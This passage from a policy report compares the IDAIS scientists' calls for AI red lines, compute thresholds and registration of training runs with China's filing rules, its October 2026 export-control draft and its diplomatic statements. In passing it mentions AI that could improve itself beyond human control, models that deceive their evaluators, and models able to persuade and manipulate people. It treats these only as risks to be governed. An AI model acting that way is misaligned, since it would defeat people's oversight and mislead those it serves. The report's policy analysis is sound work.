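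The Chinese texts are also similar in wording. Tsinghua AIR's report of the Venice statement says that the international community's first positive steps show that cooperation on AI safety is possible even when geopolitics is tense. The introduction to the Chinese CnAISDA document has a sentence with the same structure and many of the same words, but it ends by saying that the steps show countries' strong willingness to cooperate on both the development and the safe governance of AI.

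The passage on dangerous models is even closer to the Beijing statement in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text uses *fenfa* (distribution) where the English text has "proliferation", and it also includes *shouduan* (means, or levers). Both words match terms that the International Dialogues on AI Safety signatories had used in English. Someone drafting the document had probably read the statement or was working from notes based on it.

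The changes matter more for judging official support. The Beijing signatories had called on each government to stay informed about advanced AI. The CnAISDA document instead assigns this task to the international community, through "the concerted efforts of diverse stakeholders and platforms". That wording doesn't require any regulator to collect information or any company to supply it.

The Venice signatories also wanted a developer to make a safety case once its model passed an early-warning threshold. The CnAISDA document keeps the thresholds but places no obligation on the developer.

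Nobody has explained why registration disappeared. The document was written for an international event, and its authors may have thought that a domestic registration requirement did not belong there. They may also have avoided anything that a ministry would see as its own responsibility. Either way, Yao and Xue, whose institutes hosted the launch, had a chance to put the demand into a Chinese institutional text and either did not try or did not succeed.

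The name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while development remains the main priority at home.

### Government support without staff

Fu Ying wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. In July, at CnAISDA's session during WAIC, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre for innovation-driven development at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Concordia AI, which reported the remark, described it as the first public confirmation by an official.

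Huo did not say which agency supervises CnAISDA, whether any ministry pays for it or who receives its advice. CAICT's report on the security news site Secrss (2025) mentions that Huo and the executive vice mayor of Shanghai gave speeches but includes nothing they said. Most of it covers the voluntary safety commitments that CAICT and other members released at the session.

CnAISDA had very little capacity of its own in 2025. In June, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers reported the same shortages in October and added that CnAISDA still had no website in Chinese, but that article shares its authors with the June paper and is largely based on it, so it isn't independent confirmation. Separately, the Geopolitechs notes from Paris had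 described CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body".

A register needs staff to receive and check entries, so CnAISDA could not have run one in that form. It was also not designed to supervise companies. Singer and colleagues say its main job is to represent China abroad, and that it also has a role in advising the government. Its website is only in English, which makes it more useful to foreign safety institutes than to Chinese officials.

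Its influence at home therefore depends largely on its members' existing ties. CAICT is the clearest example because it tests models, drafts standards and advises the industry ministry. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the July session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Yu signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, though two of his colleagues signed the Shanghai one. His warning resembles the Beijing red line on weapons, but scientists and governments in many countries were saying the same thing by then, so his source can't be identified.

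CnAISDA was still active in July 2026. On the 18th, it held a closed-door evening meeting at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). Yao opened the meeting by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's thinking. He presented his team's work on automated testing and argued for shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks.

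More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies in China. The report mentions neither Chinese government officials nor registration, although someone may have raised registration in the open discussion, which was private. Judging by the published programme, CnAISDA's leaders now put most of their effort into testing and common standards. Reliable tests would make a register more useful, because a government could then apply a capability threshold, but it can adopt the tests without the register.

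### Zheng Nanning and the Politburo

China's top leaders also hear about AI from scientists outside IDAIS. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its second study session on AI. He had signed none of the IDAIS statements and, according to Concordia AI, had not previously spoken in public about the safety or governance of the most advanced AI.

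Singer and colleagues report that the official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Technical monitoring could include a register of large training runs, but it could equally mean watching services already in use. The phrase is too broad to count as support for the scientists' proposal.

Zheng addressed the dangers more directly three months later, in a keynote speech at WAIC. He argued that AI was beginning to show an ability to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain.

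Zheng's concern about self-improvement is close to the Beijing red line on autonomous improvement. A regulator who shared it would have good reason to want information during training, when the improvement would take place. However, Zheng did not propose a register in the remarks that Concordia AI reported, and only one of his slides dealt with safety and governance.

The July speech is also weak evidence of what he told the Politburo in April. He may have given the same warning then, or he may have spoken mostly about research and industry and developed his views on safety afterwards. His role does show that fear of losing control of AI can reach the leadership without passing through IDAIS or CnAISDA. If Beijing one day requires companies to register training runs, it will be hard to tell whether the signatories persuaded it, because officials could ignore every IDAIS statement and still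 become worried about advanced AI.

### The listing of BAAI and other limits on contact

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to its Entity List. According to an article in AI Frontiers, the government generally justifies such listings by citing an organisation's ties to foreign military activity. Organisations under American jurisdiction may not trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI, and according to the article it is likely to discourage people from meeting at all.

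The listing matters to IDAIS because BAAI co-hosted the Beijing dialogue and the Safe AI Forum is an American non-profit. An informal conversation about red lines would presumably be allowed, but sending BAAI software that tests whether a model deceives its evaluators might count as transferring technology. A small organisation that can't risk breaking the rules may decide to find another partner.

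The Shanghai dialogue took place four months after the listing, with different Chinese hosts and no signatory from BAAI. The organisers have not said that the listing was the reason, and they may have wanted to meet in Shanghai before WAIC. Foreign scientists are likely to depend on their Chinese co-host's connections to meet senior officials. BAAI had helped bring officials and company heads to the Beijing dialogue, or at least had lent the event its standing. The 2025 meetings show that the Shanghai hosts could offer similar access, but listing the Shanghai AI Lab would put that access at risk too.

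Singer and colleagues point to further obstacles in the United States, where members of Congress have proposed restricting AI research with China and policymakers fear that technical cooperation on safety could improve capabilities with military uses. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese delegates in Paris complained that the network of safety institutes under President Biden was an attempt to set testing standards without China, and some Chinese experts worried that China would respond by building a rival system. Two incompatible sets of tests would make it harder to agree on a common capability threshold for registration.

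Scientists who join a dialogue remotely can help draft a statement but will probably miss the private conversations around a meeting with officials. Bengio took part in the Shanghai dialogue remotely, according to 古's report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and Hinton joined the Venice dialogue remotely. Neither account gives a reason.

The organisers have nevertheless stayed in contact with their Chinese partners. According to Tsinghua University, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to its College of AI in March 2026 for a seminar with Yao and other experts. The university described the visit as academic and mentioned no officials.

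### Coverage in the Chinese press

Officials who never met the scientists could have read about their work in the state media, but might have learned little of the detail that way. For example, 古's short article of July 2025 reports the Shanghai dialogue prominently, names Yao, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and explains that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control or fall into criminals' hands. It leaves out the call for mandatory safety evaluations and the meetings with officials.

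The article also covers the 2024 Beijing statement, and describes the scientists as wanting the industry to put a *jinguzhou* on AI. This is the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves in the novel *Journey to the West*. Chinese readers would recognise the image as a call for restraint, but they would not learn from the article that the scientists had asked the government to register models and training runs.

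One article is not enough to judge state media as a whole, and this one is too short for much regulatory detail. Its favourable treatment of the subject suggests that the scientists' warnings were acceptable to a state outlet. But an official who wanted to know about registration would have needed the full statements.

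## What do China's own rules require developers to register?

Chinese companies must register services and exports, but starting a large training run triggers neither requirement. A company must file an algorithm or chatbot with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), if it offers the product to the public. Since 16 October 2026, it must also register with the Ministry of Commerce before transferring certain AI technologies abroad. The draft list for those exports includes a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so Chinese officials have now proposed a numerical threshold for very large models, though for a different purpose from the scientists'. The official text closest to the scientists' demand is a non-binding framework from 2024.

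### How a company files an algorithm or a chatbot

China built up its filing procedure (*bei'an*) one technology at a time. The first rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. Interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

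The trigger is much the same in all three. A provider must file, and carry out a security assessment, if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning it could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. A news feed and a general chatbot both qualify, regardless of the size of the model behind them.

The provider of a recommendation algorithm has ten working days from starting the service to enter its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment in the CAC's online system. The CAC then has thirty working days to check the entry and issue a filing number, which the provider must display to users.

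Registering a generative AI service takes longer, and in practice the company files before launch. It tests its own model and writes a safety assessment, which it sends to the provincial office of the CAC with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials test the model themselves and forward the case to Beijing. The service can open once the CAC has accepted the filing. The procedure works more like a licence than the notification its name suggests, because a company whose chatbot fails has to fix it and try again.

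TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the pass marks in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. Under the 2024 document, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

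Most of the 31 risks concern a chatbot's output, such as attacks on the political system, discriminatory remarks or someone's private data. A model could pass the filing tests and still cross the scientists' red lines on cyberattacks or weapons. A harmless model could also fail the tests for answering political questions badly.

Companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC announced another 48 for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868 by the end of April.

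A second list covers applications that use a model somebody else has already filed. For example, a travel company that adds a chatbot built on another firm's model registers with the local office of the CAC instead of repeating the whole procedure. The same announcements add up to 530 such applications by the end of April. The Chinese word for this lighter step, and for registration in the new export rules, is *dengji*, while the scientists used *zhuce*.

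### Models that nobody outside the company uses

The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Beijing laboratory in the earlier example would therefore not have to file anything with the CAC about its training run of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP until it offered a chatbot to the public, by which time the model would be finished.

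The CAC probably knows a good deal about the leading laboratories anyway, from their earlier filings and ordinary contact. But that knowledge depends on relationships, so a foreign government could not rely on it as it could on a legal duty to report.

Ethics review applies closer to the research stage. Measures in force since December 2023 require universities, institutes and companies to obtain ethical approval for sensitive research and to register the riskiest projects on a national platform. These include developing algorithm models that can mobilise public opinion. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI, as Geopolitechs reported in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The system relies mainly on institutions to review their own work.

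This is the only Chinese procedure that can put a project on a government platform before there is a product. But it is a poor substitute for the register the scientists wanted, because each institution first judges for itself whether its project is sensitive, and the 2023 list does not use computing power as a criterion. A laboratory might have to enter a modest system for steering opinion on social media but not a much larger model for chemistry.

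### New products on the list in 2026

Most of the other changes in 2026 concern particular kinds of product. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao lists three developments in July, on ethics, AI agents and "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning chatbots that behave like a friend or partner. Zhao sees them as a move from broad principles towards detailed, risk-based rules.

The rules on human-like chatbots set a threshold based on the number of users, because the regulator is worried about users. According to the newsletter asiabits, which described the rules before they were final, a service would need a security review once it had more than 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A companion app with 150,000 monthly users would exceed that threshold even if it ran on a small model, while a far more capable model used only by a few hundred engineers would not. Some large platforms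 have suspended their role-playing features while they review them, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

The same article reports that financial regulators are drafting guidelines under which banks and insurers would file "external model deployments" with the CAC. Depending on how the regulators define "external", a bank might have to file a model that only its own staff use, which would extend the present system. Even then, the bank would be filing its use of the model, and the company that trained the model would have no new duty.

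### The export list of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). With immediate effect, and until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the Ministry of Commerce's online system before they export any technology on the draft list.

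The announcement leaves the technical tests to an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), from a small explainer site, quotes the annex item by item. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

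Rong (2026), in the magazine *South Reviews*, gives the same three tests and also treats them as alternatives. So does Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Since all three sources agree, the figures seem to describe the draft accurately, though the ministries could still change them.

The compute figure is the same as California's. The parameter test can catch models that the compute test misses. Take one with 2 trillion parameters, of which only 50 billion are active, and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

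6 × (50 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, yet the model would need a licence because of its size. Size is a crude guide to ability, since a developer can build a very large network and train it badly. But it is easy to check, because an official can count the parameters in a file, whereas the amount of computation has to come from the developer's records.

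The ranking test is the most unusual of the three. It depends on whether a model ranks in the top ten, so the threshold rises as models improve. If ten better models appeared next month, a model that needed a licence today might no longer need one, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. A regulator also could not use the test during training, because a model has no public ranking until its developer has released it or at least submitted it for evaluation.

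Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below that threshold but ranks in the top ten. Most of these would be exempt in practice, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights, as Moonshot and Alibaba have for the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it. The ministry itself has not named any models, and Token Runner could not confirm which ones the list would include.

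Other items on the list don't depend on size. The draft would ban companies from exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require a licence for those trained on less sensitive "important data". It also restricts advanced agents, AI chip designs and the technology for linking more than 10,000 accelerator chips. One test for agents is whether they can break a task into at least 20 steps with 90% of them succeeding, so the drafters were willing to set quite precise capability thresholds.

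### What counts as an export

During the temporary period, a company must register in three situations: when it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The entry records the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal.

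Foreigners can keep using Chinese models online. The ministry's spokesperson said that the controls do not cover access through a programming interface, an app or a website, even if the model is on the restricted list. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that using a service is different from receiving the technology behind it. A bank in Malaysia could send questions to a restricted model in China without anyone having to register. If the bank wanted a copy on its own servers, the developer would have to register first and, once the catalogue is final, obtain a licence.

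Publishing a model's weights falls between the two. Caixin (财新网), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), noted that models already released are exempt and that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The spokesperson said these licences let the technology leave the country almost as soon as the company declares it. For now, developers register, and Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both done so and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, which means the process took six days at most. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, according to Token Runner.

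Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October. Registration is required until a final version takes effect, when licensing replaces it for the restricted technologies.

### Why an export register is a different thing

The duty to register an export begins when someone abroad is about to receive the technology, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted registration to begin with the training run. A developer could therefore train a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, five times the threshold, and use it inside China for years without entering it in the export register.

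The entries would not help much with safety either. They include the buyer, the country and the price, but the published list of required items does not include test results, the location of the chips or the safeguards on the model. An exporter presumably has to calculate its training computation to know whether it must register, but the company makes that calculation for itself.

The ministry said in a question-and-answer text, carried by the news site ifeng, that the temporary register was meant to help it learn how much demand there was for exporting these technologies, manage them better and prevent "potential export risks". Yuyuan Tantian said the rules target exporting, not the technology itself.

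Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The new duty to register a foreign change of control would alert the government to such a deal early. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the proposal to competition with Washington, although the ministry says it is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

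Safety is also a real aim of the draft. The spokesperson said that some of the listed technologies could harm "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained them, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control at all times. The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and would restrict AI that helps find software flaws. These abilities are close to those that worried the scientists in Beijing and London. But an export ban would still let companies build attack tools, which the scientists' red line on cyberattacks would rule out anywhere.

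The export draft also settles some practical matters that the scientists left open. It includes specific numbers, and the ministry can revise them, having promised to drop technologies from the list as they become outdated. The industry also helped to write the draft. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began consulting leading companies in the first half of 2026 and kept adjusting the technical criteria afterwards. Beijing could build on this work if it ever wanted a domestic register for large models.

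### Frameworks and company promises

Thresholds appear more often in non-binding documents. The most relevant is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. As part of managing AI by type and level of risk, it recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold", as well as those used in particular industries. It also recommends safety protection for these systems throughout their life, from design and research to maintenance.

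The TC260 framework, which has official backing, recommended threshold-based registration six months after the Beijing statement. Like the scientists' phrase, its wording combines computing power with ability and is vague about the number. Unlike their phrase, it refers to systems rather than training runs, so a developer could reasonably read it as applying to a finished product. TC260 writes standards and guidance, and companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law. The recommendation shows that people close to the regulator found the idea respectable in 2024, but the CAC has not turned it into a rule.

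A second version, released in September 2025, covers severe risks in more detail, including loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes sorting risks into five levels, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Intelligence is a kind of capability criterion, but the framework gives no test score at which a system would move from one level to the next. This version does not bind companies either.

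The industry's own commitments contain no thresholds. In December 2024 the seventeen companies that signed the industry alliance's text promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The version that CAICT launched in July 2025 builds on these promises. A company that broke them would risk embarrassment, and perhaps criticism from a think tank under its own ministry, but no legal penalty. The promise of openness is made to the public and does not commit companies to reporting individual models to a regulator.

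The most detailed Chinese thresholds are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of the most advanced models that Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them, much like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and restricted deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

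The laboratory applied these lines to existing models in a technical report the same month and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. So Chinese researchers can already sort models by dangerous ability, at least roughly. But a developer adopts the framework voluntarily, judges its own model, and does not have to tell anyone if the model reaches a yellow line.

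### A party decision and several draft laws

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a supervision system for AI safety in a decision on economic reform. Such decisions set a direction for ministries and lawmakers, but this one does not specify whether the system should include a register or a threshold. A 2024 draft law by a group of legal academics would place heavier duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would instead require permits for risky activities on a negative list. Zhejiang University added a proposal in October 2026, judging by a headline on Caixin's site. None of these drafts has legal force. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no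 official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

### The rules beside the scientists' demand

For comparison, the first row of the table gives the Beijing statement's demand. The next five rows are binding rules, the last of which is temporary. The remaining three instruments are voluntary.

| Instrument | Trigger | Moment | Regulator | Purpose |
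|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | A model or training run above a compute or capability threshold | Not fixed, but early enough to cover training runs | National governments | Seeing the most advanced AI and stopping dangerous models |
| Algorithm filing | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Within ten working days of launch | CAC | Control of online content, protection of users |
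| Generative AI filing | The same, for services that generate content | Before launch, in practice | CAC and its provincial offices | Keeping illegal and harmful answers off public services |
| Application registration | A public application that calls a filed model | When the application goes online | Local CAC offices | Linking products to filed models |
| Ethics review | Sensitive research, with the riskiest projects entered on a national platform | Before the research begins | The institution itself, under ministry supervision | Ethical conduct of research |
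| Export registration, from October 2026 | A listed technology going to a foreign owner, user or controller; for large models, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Before export | Ministry of Commerce | Learning about export demand and preventing export risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Computing and reasoning capacity above an unstated threshold, or use in certain industries | Not stated | None named | Safety over a system's whole life |
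| Industry commitments, 2024 and 2025 | A company's signature | From signing | None; CAICT follows them up | Good practice and public trust |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Yellow and red lines for dangerous abilities | During development and before deployment | None; the developer decides | Preventing severe risks |

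## What does the Chinese government say to other states about thresholds and red lines?

Chinese leaders tell other states that people must always control AI, and that governments should monitor its risks and prepare for emergencies. The four texts in the table below, which China presented to other countries between 2023 and 2026, don't mention the scientists' more specific ideas of registration, compute thresholds and red lines. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The published descriptions of those talks don't mention thresholds or registration either.

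The column on the 2025 Action Plan follows Concordia AI's summary of its safety provisions.

| Scientists' term | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Chair's statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | No | No | No |
| Compute or capability threshold | No, but management by tiers | No | No | No, but management by tiers |
| Red lines | No | No | No, but a safety "bottom line" | No, but a safety "bottom line" |
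| Testing | Yes, of risk levels | Yes, with mutual recognition | No, but technical monitoring | No, but technical monitoring |
| Audit | AI should be "auditable" | No, but traceability | No | No |
| Early warning | No | No, but sharing of threat information | Yes, without thresholds | Yes, without thresholds |
| Market access as a penalty | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes, once | No |
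| Human control | Yes | No, but in the premier's speech | Yes | Yes |

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) in the same month as the Oxford dialogue, so neither is likely to have influenced the other. The initiative is a short list of principles for all countries. The government wanted states to develop a system for testing and assessing risk levels, and to manage AI by type and tier (*fenlei fenji guanli*).

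A state could use a compute threshold to separate one tier of AI from the next, or it could sort AI by use, with medical diagnosis in a high tier and film recommendations in a low one. If it sorted by use, it would learn nothing about a large model until someone put the model to a high-tier use, such as diagnosing patients in a hospital.

The Initiative also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build technology that is auditable (*ke shenhe*), open to supervision and traceable. The IDAIS signatories wanted independent auditors to examine companies, and later an international audit of each country's rules. The Chinese government described auditability as a quality of the technology and did not say who would do the auditing.

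The Initiative also supported discussion under the United Nations of an international body to coordinate AI development, safety and governance. Eleven months later, the Venice signatories proposed a body that would make sure states adopted minimum safety measures. A Chinese diplomat could have cited the Initiative to support creating an international body, but not to support obliging states to adopt such measures.

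### The Action Plan of July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at WAIC in Shanghai, which opened on 26 July, the day after the scientists finished their dialogue in the same city. Concordia AI counts 13 proposals in it. The safety provisions include risk assessments, emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and more money for interpretability research. The plan also includes a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, which are much milder than the Oxford demand to register every open-source copy of a powerful model.

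The proposal most relevant to thresholds is for shared testing platforms whose results countries would recognise. Suppose Chinese testers find that a model completes 60% of a cyberattack exercise, while British testers, using a harder exercise, get 30%. The model would then exceed a 50% capability threshold in China but not in Britain. Mutual recognition would help prevent this, so it is useful groundwork for a common threshold, but states can recognise each other's tests without requiring anyone to register a model.

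The plan could have used the scientists' terms. That same month, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their framework of red and yellow lines for dangerous abilities, but Concordia AI lists neither kind of line among the plan's provisions.

The plan is also weaker evidence of government policy than the Initiative. Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. In his opening speech, which carried more authority, Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI, but the published summary added little to what he had said the year before.

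### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

Xi opened the next conference himself on 17 July 2026. The audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The People's Daily printed the full text of Xi's speech as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026).

The second of Xi's four proposals, on risk, called for laws and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues found almost the same list of systems in the readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, so Xi was telling foreign leaders what the party had already told its own officials. He ended the list by saying that AI must always be kept under human control. The 2023 Initiative uses the same Chinese wording for that phrase, which makes it the most consistent commitment in these texts.

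Three of his other phrases come close to the scientists' terms:

- *Fengxian yujing* (risk warning) shares a word with *yujing yuzhi*, the Venice statement's early-warning threshold. Xi used the word for warning without the word for threshold, as the drafters of CnAISDA's Chinese document had done. Officials running such a system would decide case by case when to worry.
- *Anquan dixian* (safety bottom line) is a minimum that must hold, whereas a red line (*hongxian*) marks something nobody may do. The two can amount to the same rule. But the Beijing signatories listed five red lines, and Xi did not say what was below his bottom line.
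- *Fangfan shikong* (guarding against loss of control) came near the end. Xi said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures of this kind must improve.

The last phrase is the best evidence in these texts that the scientists' central fear appears in Chinese diplomacy. *Shikong* can describe any situation getting out of control, but Xi had already spoken of keeping AI under human control, so the narrower reading, that humans lose control of AI, is plausible. He did not name any of the measures, which could include a register of large training runs or a switch for turning a system off.

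Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, though Chinese officials often make this complaint about American export controls. If foreign negotiators quote the earlier part of his paragraph on risk, Chinese officials will probably raise this objection in reply.

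### The chair's statement and a new organisation

The conference also produced a 15-point chair's statement. Such a statement is normally the host's account of a meeting and is not signed by other governments, so this one mainly shows what China was willing to say publicly to delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations.

The seventh point repeats Xi's list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems and adds that states should "explore" management by type and tier. This wording is slightly softer than in the 2023 Initiative, where the government wanted states to put such management into practice. The Initiative also included the word for testing, which appears in neither of the 2026 texts.

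The eighth point is the closest to the scientists' subject. It warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, also a concern of the London signatories three months earlier. It says the world's leading AI companies should be cautious in research and development, fit large models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. This passage covers development as well as release, but it is advice to companies and does not ask them to tell any government that they are training a model.

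The English version, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), contains the word "thresholds" in its fourteenth point, on reducing the "costs and thresholds" of international cooperation. The Chinese word there is *menkan*, literally a doorsill, meaning a barrier to entry. The scientists' technical term, *yuzhi*, does not appear.

The chair's statement leaves out two of Xi's phrases. The complaint about national security may have been too pointed for a statement on behalf of a whole conference. The omission of loss of control is harder to explain, since few governments would object to preventing it. Perhaps the drafters thought the sentence on human control already covered it.

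During the conference, governments signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang had proposed such a body a year earlier. At that stage, its three aims were cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap in access to AI, and coordinated governance. Chinese media then described Shanghai as its tentative home, and its headquarters will now be there. WAICO will be open to all countries. The chair's statement calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI.

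The Venice signatories also wanted an international body, but WAICO has a different purpose. Its published description is mostly about helping developing countries build, use and govern AI, and lists respect for national sovereignty among the founding principles. The description includes no safety tests, audits or common standards for registration. WAICO could conceivably help a member set up a register if asked, but the sovereignty principle makes it much less likely to audit a member's rules and recommend that other countries bar that member's products.

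### Equal access and technological barriers

Two of China's commitments to other states make a compute threshold awkward for its diplomats. The first is equal access. The government wrote in the Initiative that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Xi warned in 2026 against creating a new historical injustice and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

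Countries that are behind in AI can see a rule that applies above a certain amount of computation as a limit on their own progress. The companies with models above the threshold are mostly American and Chinese, and a country that reached it ten years later would face rules that earlier countries had written. China presents itself as the defender of these latecomers, so it has a diplomatic reason not to propose a threshold.

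The second commitment is to oppose technological barriers. The Initiative condemns exclusive groups, technology monopolies, and unilateral measures that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, partly based on their computing performance. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China.

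Chinese officials could see a register as a way to enforce export controls on chips. If its entries showed foreign auditors where a Chinese company kept its chips and how large its training runs were, the auditors could estimate how many advanced chips the company had and perhaps how it had obtained them. The penalty the Beijing signatories proposed, loss of market access, would add to the suspicion. Chinese officials have not published this argument, but it follows easily from what they say about export controls.

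Registration need not restrict anyone's access to chips, however. A developer that registers a training run informs its own government, and can still buy chips and finish the run. Few developing countries would have anything to register. At the rate used in the earlier examples, a national project with 500 H100 chips would need about 19 months of continuous training to reach the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single threshold would also fit the Initiative's call for equal rules. China's ministries used a compute threshold in their export proposal of October 2026 to decide which models foreigners may receive, so they can hardly object to compute thresholds in principle.

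This reply is convincing for a register that only provides information. It does not cover the other parts of the Beijing scheme, because foreign audits and the loss of markets could restrict what a country's companies do. A government that wanted Chinese agreement might propose national registers first and leave out chips and market access. The two sides could begin by exchanging only the number of runs above the threshold, though Washington might object that it could not check the Chinese figure.

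### From Geneva to the Washington summit

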